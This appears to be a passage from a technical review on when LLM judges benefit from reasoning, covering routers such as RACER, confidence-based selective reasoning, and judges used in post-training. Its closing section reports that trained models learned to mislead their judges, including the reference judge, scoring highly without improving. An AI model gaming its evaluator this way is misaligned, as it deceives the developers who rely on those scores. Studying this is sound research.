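More reasoning doesn't always improve judging in mathematics either. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and at high effort on 200 gradings. Reasoning rose from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per grading and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61, but agreement on which proofs pass stayed at 84%. Ten verdicts changed, but their effects on agreement cancelled out. With so few changes, the 95% interval for the difference in agreement runs about 3 points either side of zero, so a small gain remains possible. More reasoning did help GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose agreement rose from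 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting.

*SLMJury* (2026) also finds that the value of longer reasoning depends on the task. When small judges are allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 10, the same judge can improve in one domain and get worse in another.

### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning helps on only some pairs, a developer can save money by using it selectively. Having the judge itself pick those pairs doesn't work. When *Reasoning Is Not Free* prompted the Qwen3 models to label each pair by whether they needed reasoning to judge it, they labeled more than 99% of pairs as needing it.

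The paper's alternative is RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing). Its router is a small neural network that uses numerical representations of the prompt and both answers to decide whether the judge should reason. To train it, the researchers ran the judge with and without reasoning on about 40,000 labelled pairs, half from Skywork's preference data and half from mathematics and code. They recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it used.

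A router can fail if the questions change after training. RACER therefore plans for the worst mix of questions within a set distance of the training mix:

maximise over π: min A(π, q), subject to max T(π, q) ≤ C, for all q with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ δ

Here π is the router's rule for choosing a mode, p is the training mix and q is a shifted mix. A is accuracy, T is average token use and C is the budget. KL divergence measures how far q is from p, and δ is its upper limit.

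RACER gives more weight to training pairs that the judge gets wrong and to pairs that use many tokens. In the main benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as a right one. Those tests did not include the extra weight for high token use, so the results show that RACER protects against a loss of accuracy, but not that it prevents overspending.

An example shows how a router can save money. Take 100 Chat pairs and 100 Reasoning pairs from RewardBench, and suppose that a standard verdict costs 1 unit and a reasoned one costs 6. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reasoning corrected 2.66% of the 4B judge's Chat verdicts and made 1.82% wrong. On the Reasoning split, it corrected 16.58% and made 1.72% wrong. Using reasoning on all 200 pairs would therefore add a net 15.7 correct verdicts, at an average cost of 6 units per verdict.

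With a budget of 3.5, the judge can reason on half the pairs. Choosing them at random would add about 7.9 correct verdicts. Choosing only pairs in the Reasoning category would add 14.9, which is 95% of the gain from reasoning on every pair, at 58% of the cost. A perfect router would use reasoning only on the 19 or so pairs where it corrects a wrong verdict, at an average cost of about 1.5.

### How well the router works

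The clearest comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the standard judge and a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning judge.

| Method | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.32 | 1.00 |
| Choose at random | 73.01 | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget 2.5 | 80.41 | 2.45 |
| Choose at random | 74.99 | 2.88 |
| RACER, budget 3 | 80.87 | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.93 | 4.12 |

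RACER beats random choice by 7.4 points at the lower budget and 5.9 at the higher one, at almost the same cost. With a budget of 3, it also scores about a point higher than always using reasoning, at 70% of the cost. It scores higher because it can skip reasoning in some of the cases where reasoning would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Part of the saving comes from choosing pairs that need less reasoning. The random method reasons as often as RACER does, but at a budget of 2 it cost 2.44 while RACER cost 2.05. (That is also slightly over the budget.)

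With a budget of 4, the Qwen3 judges averaged 72.2% at 1.7B, 85.8% at 4B and 90.0% at 8B, compared with 78.35%, 86.50% and 87.86% when they always reasoned. The 1.7B judge missed most of the gain because full reasoning takes 19 times as much compute, so it could reason on only a small share of pairs within the budget. The 4B judge came close to its always-reasoning accuracy with a little over half the compute, and the 8B judge exceeded its own by about two points. That lead is uncertain because the figures come from separate tables that may average the benchmarks differently.

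Three existing routers came close to RACER in the same Qwen3 test, with the best trailing it by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from routing itself rather than from RACER's particular method.

Protecting the router against a change in questions did matter in a separate experiment with the 4B judge. The researchers trained the router on safety prompts, where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a standard verdict, and tested it on pairs where reasoning cost 4.7 times as much. The protected version, which gave extra weight to expensive pairs, stayed within a budget of 2 but was less accurate than the unprotected one. A developer with a strict spending limit may accept the lower accuracy.

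Other routers choose between separate models. *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* finds that some judges suit structured reasoning tasks, while others are cheaper or better suited to writing and roleplay.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

RACER decides whether to use reasoning before the judge has given any verdict. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge answer immediately and reason only if that answer seems uncertain. They trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on 20,000 pairs, first to choose an answer with a single token and then, through reinforcement learning, to reason before choosing.

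The model assigns a probability to each of the two answers, A and B. The first test of confidence is the gap between them:

confidence = |P(A) − P(B)|

The 8B model counts as uncertain when the gap between its probabilities for A and B is below 0.642. If the two probabilities add up to 1, neither answer has more than about an 82% chance. A second test checks how much probability the model gives to tokens other than A and B. The model reasons only if both tests indicate uncertainty.

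Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the 8B model scored 77.6% when it gave immediate verdicts, 84.2% when it always reasoned and 84.3% when it reasoned selectively. Selective reasoning used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning and took 27% less time.

| Split, 8B model | Immediate | Always reasons | Selective | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 88.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 36.5% |
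| RewardBench Chat Hard | 84.2 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 34.2% |
| RewardBench Safety | 86.3 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 38.8% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 89.1 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 46.1% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 32.1% |
| RM-Bench Math | 75.7 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 13.7% |
| RM-Bench Code | 64.9 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 21.4% |
| RM-Bench Safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 54.2% |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 1.7% |
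| JudgeBench Reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 3.9% |
| JudgeBench Math | 78.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 11.1% |
| JudgeBench Coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 22.5% |

Always reasoning improves scores most on logic, mathematics and code, although on RewardBench it helps Chat slightly more than Reasoning. Chat Hard scores barely change, which is consistent with the idea that training can teach a judge to recognise misleading answers without reasoning. On RM-Bench Chat, the immediate verdicts score 82.7%, slightly above ReasonGRM's 82.1%.

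A judge's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to where reasoning helps. On JudgeBench Knowledge, the 8B model was unsure so often that it reasoned on 97% of pairs, even though always reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy. The 4B model lost more accuracy, falling from 63.6% with immediate verdicts to 57.7% with selective reasoning. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge will be unsure, but reasoning may not supply that knowledge. RACER could in principle learn to skip such questions, because its training takes into account whether reasoning helped.

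Wu and colleagues count JudgeBench as 700 verdicts, and report that reasoning by the 8B model corrected 180 of them and made 127 correct ones wrong. A router that always chose the right mode when either was right could reach 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for selective reasoning. No real router is likely to reach 90.3%, because some verdicts probably change by chance between runs.

A developer who cares mainly about cost may do better using only the gap between P(A) and P(B). At the 8B model size, this simpler rule saved about 41% of tokens on average, nearly twice as many as the two tests together, and average accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 84.1%.

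An earlier system, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sends pairs that a fast reward model is unsure about to a separate, stronger judge. This works better than sending randomly chosen pairs at the same cost. Wu and colleagues instead combine fast scoring and reasoning in one model, which avoids running a second model and lets the judge reuse the computation already done on the prompt when it starts to reason.

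### Is accuracy the right measure?

Developers also use judges to train other models, and a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful a judge is for this. Training pushes a model toward answers that the judge scores highly, and the many answers it produces along the way can expose weaknesses in the judge that a benchmark's fixed set of answers does not.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared standard and reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers. They had a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. The standard judges learned to predict the score directly, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

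The researchers next used these judges to train three small language models, then had the reference judge score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge before this training (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and how the trained models' scores changed.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Scores from the reference judge |
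|---|---|---|
| Standard, 14B | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| Standard, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Failed to stay high |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Failed to stay high |
| Reasoning, 4B, after imitation | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, after imitation | 89.34 | Kept rising |

On agreement alone, the 14B standard judge was better than the 4B reasoning judge, but models trained with the standard judge earned almost perfect scores from it while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger standard judges delayed this failure but didn't prevent it. Rubrics didn't prevent it either, although they gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table.

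Reasoning alone was not enough to produce lasting gains. The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the one trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning succeeded. The standard judges were trained on the reference judge's scores, and one also had rubrics written by the reference judge, but none had access to its reasoning. So the successful reasoning judges had information that the standard judges lacked, as well as more room to reason.

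Longer reasoning helped too. Agreement for an 8B judge was 79.88 with an average of 43 reasoning tokens, 85.99 with about 200, and 89.34 with about 980. Models trained with the longest-reasoning judge also received the highest average scores from the reference judge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each model and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours per full run. Training was about six times slower with judges that compare answers in pairs than with judges that score each answer alone, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

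The trained models also learned to mislead judges, including the reference judge. That judge was a language model, so its scores don't establish that people would prefer the answers. The study gives a good reason to test a judge in training before relying on its benchmark score, but we would need human ratings of the resulting models to show that the reasoning judge was worth the money.
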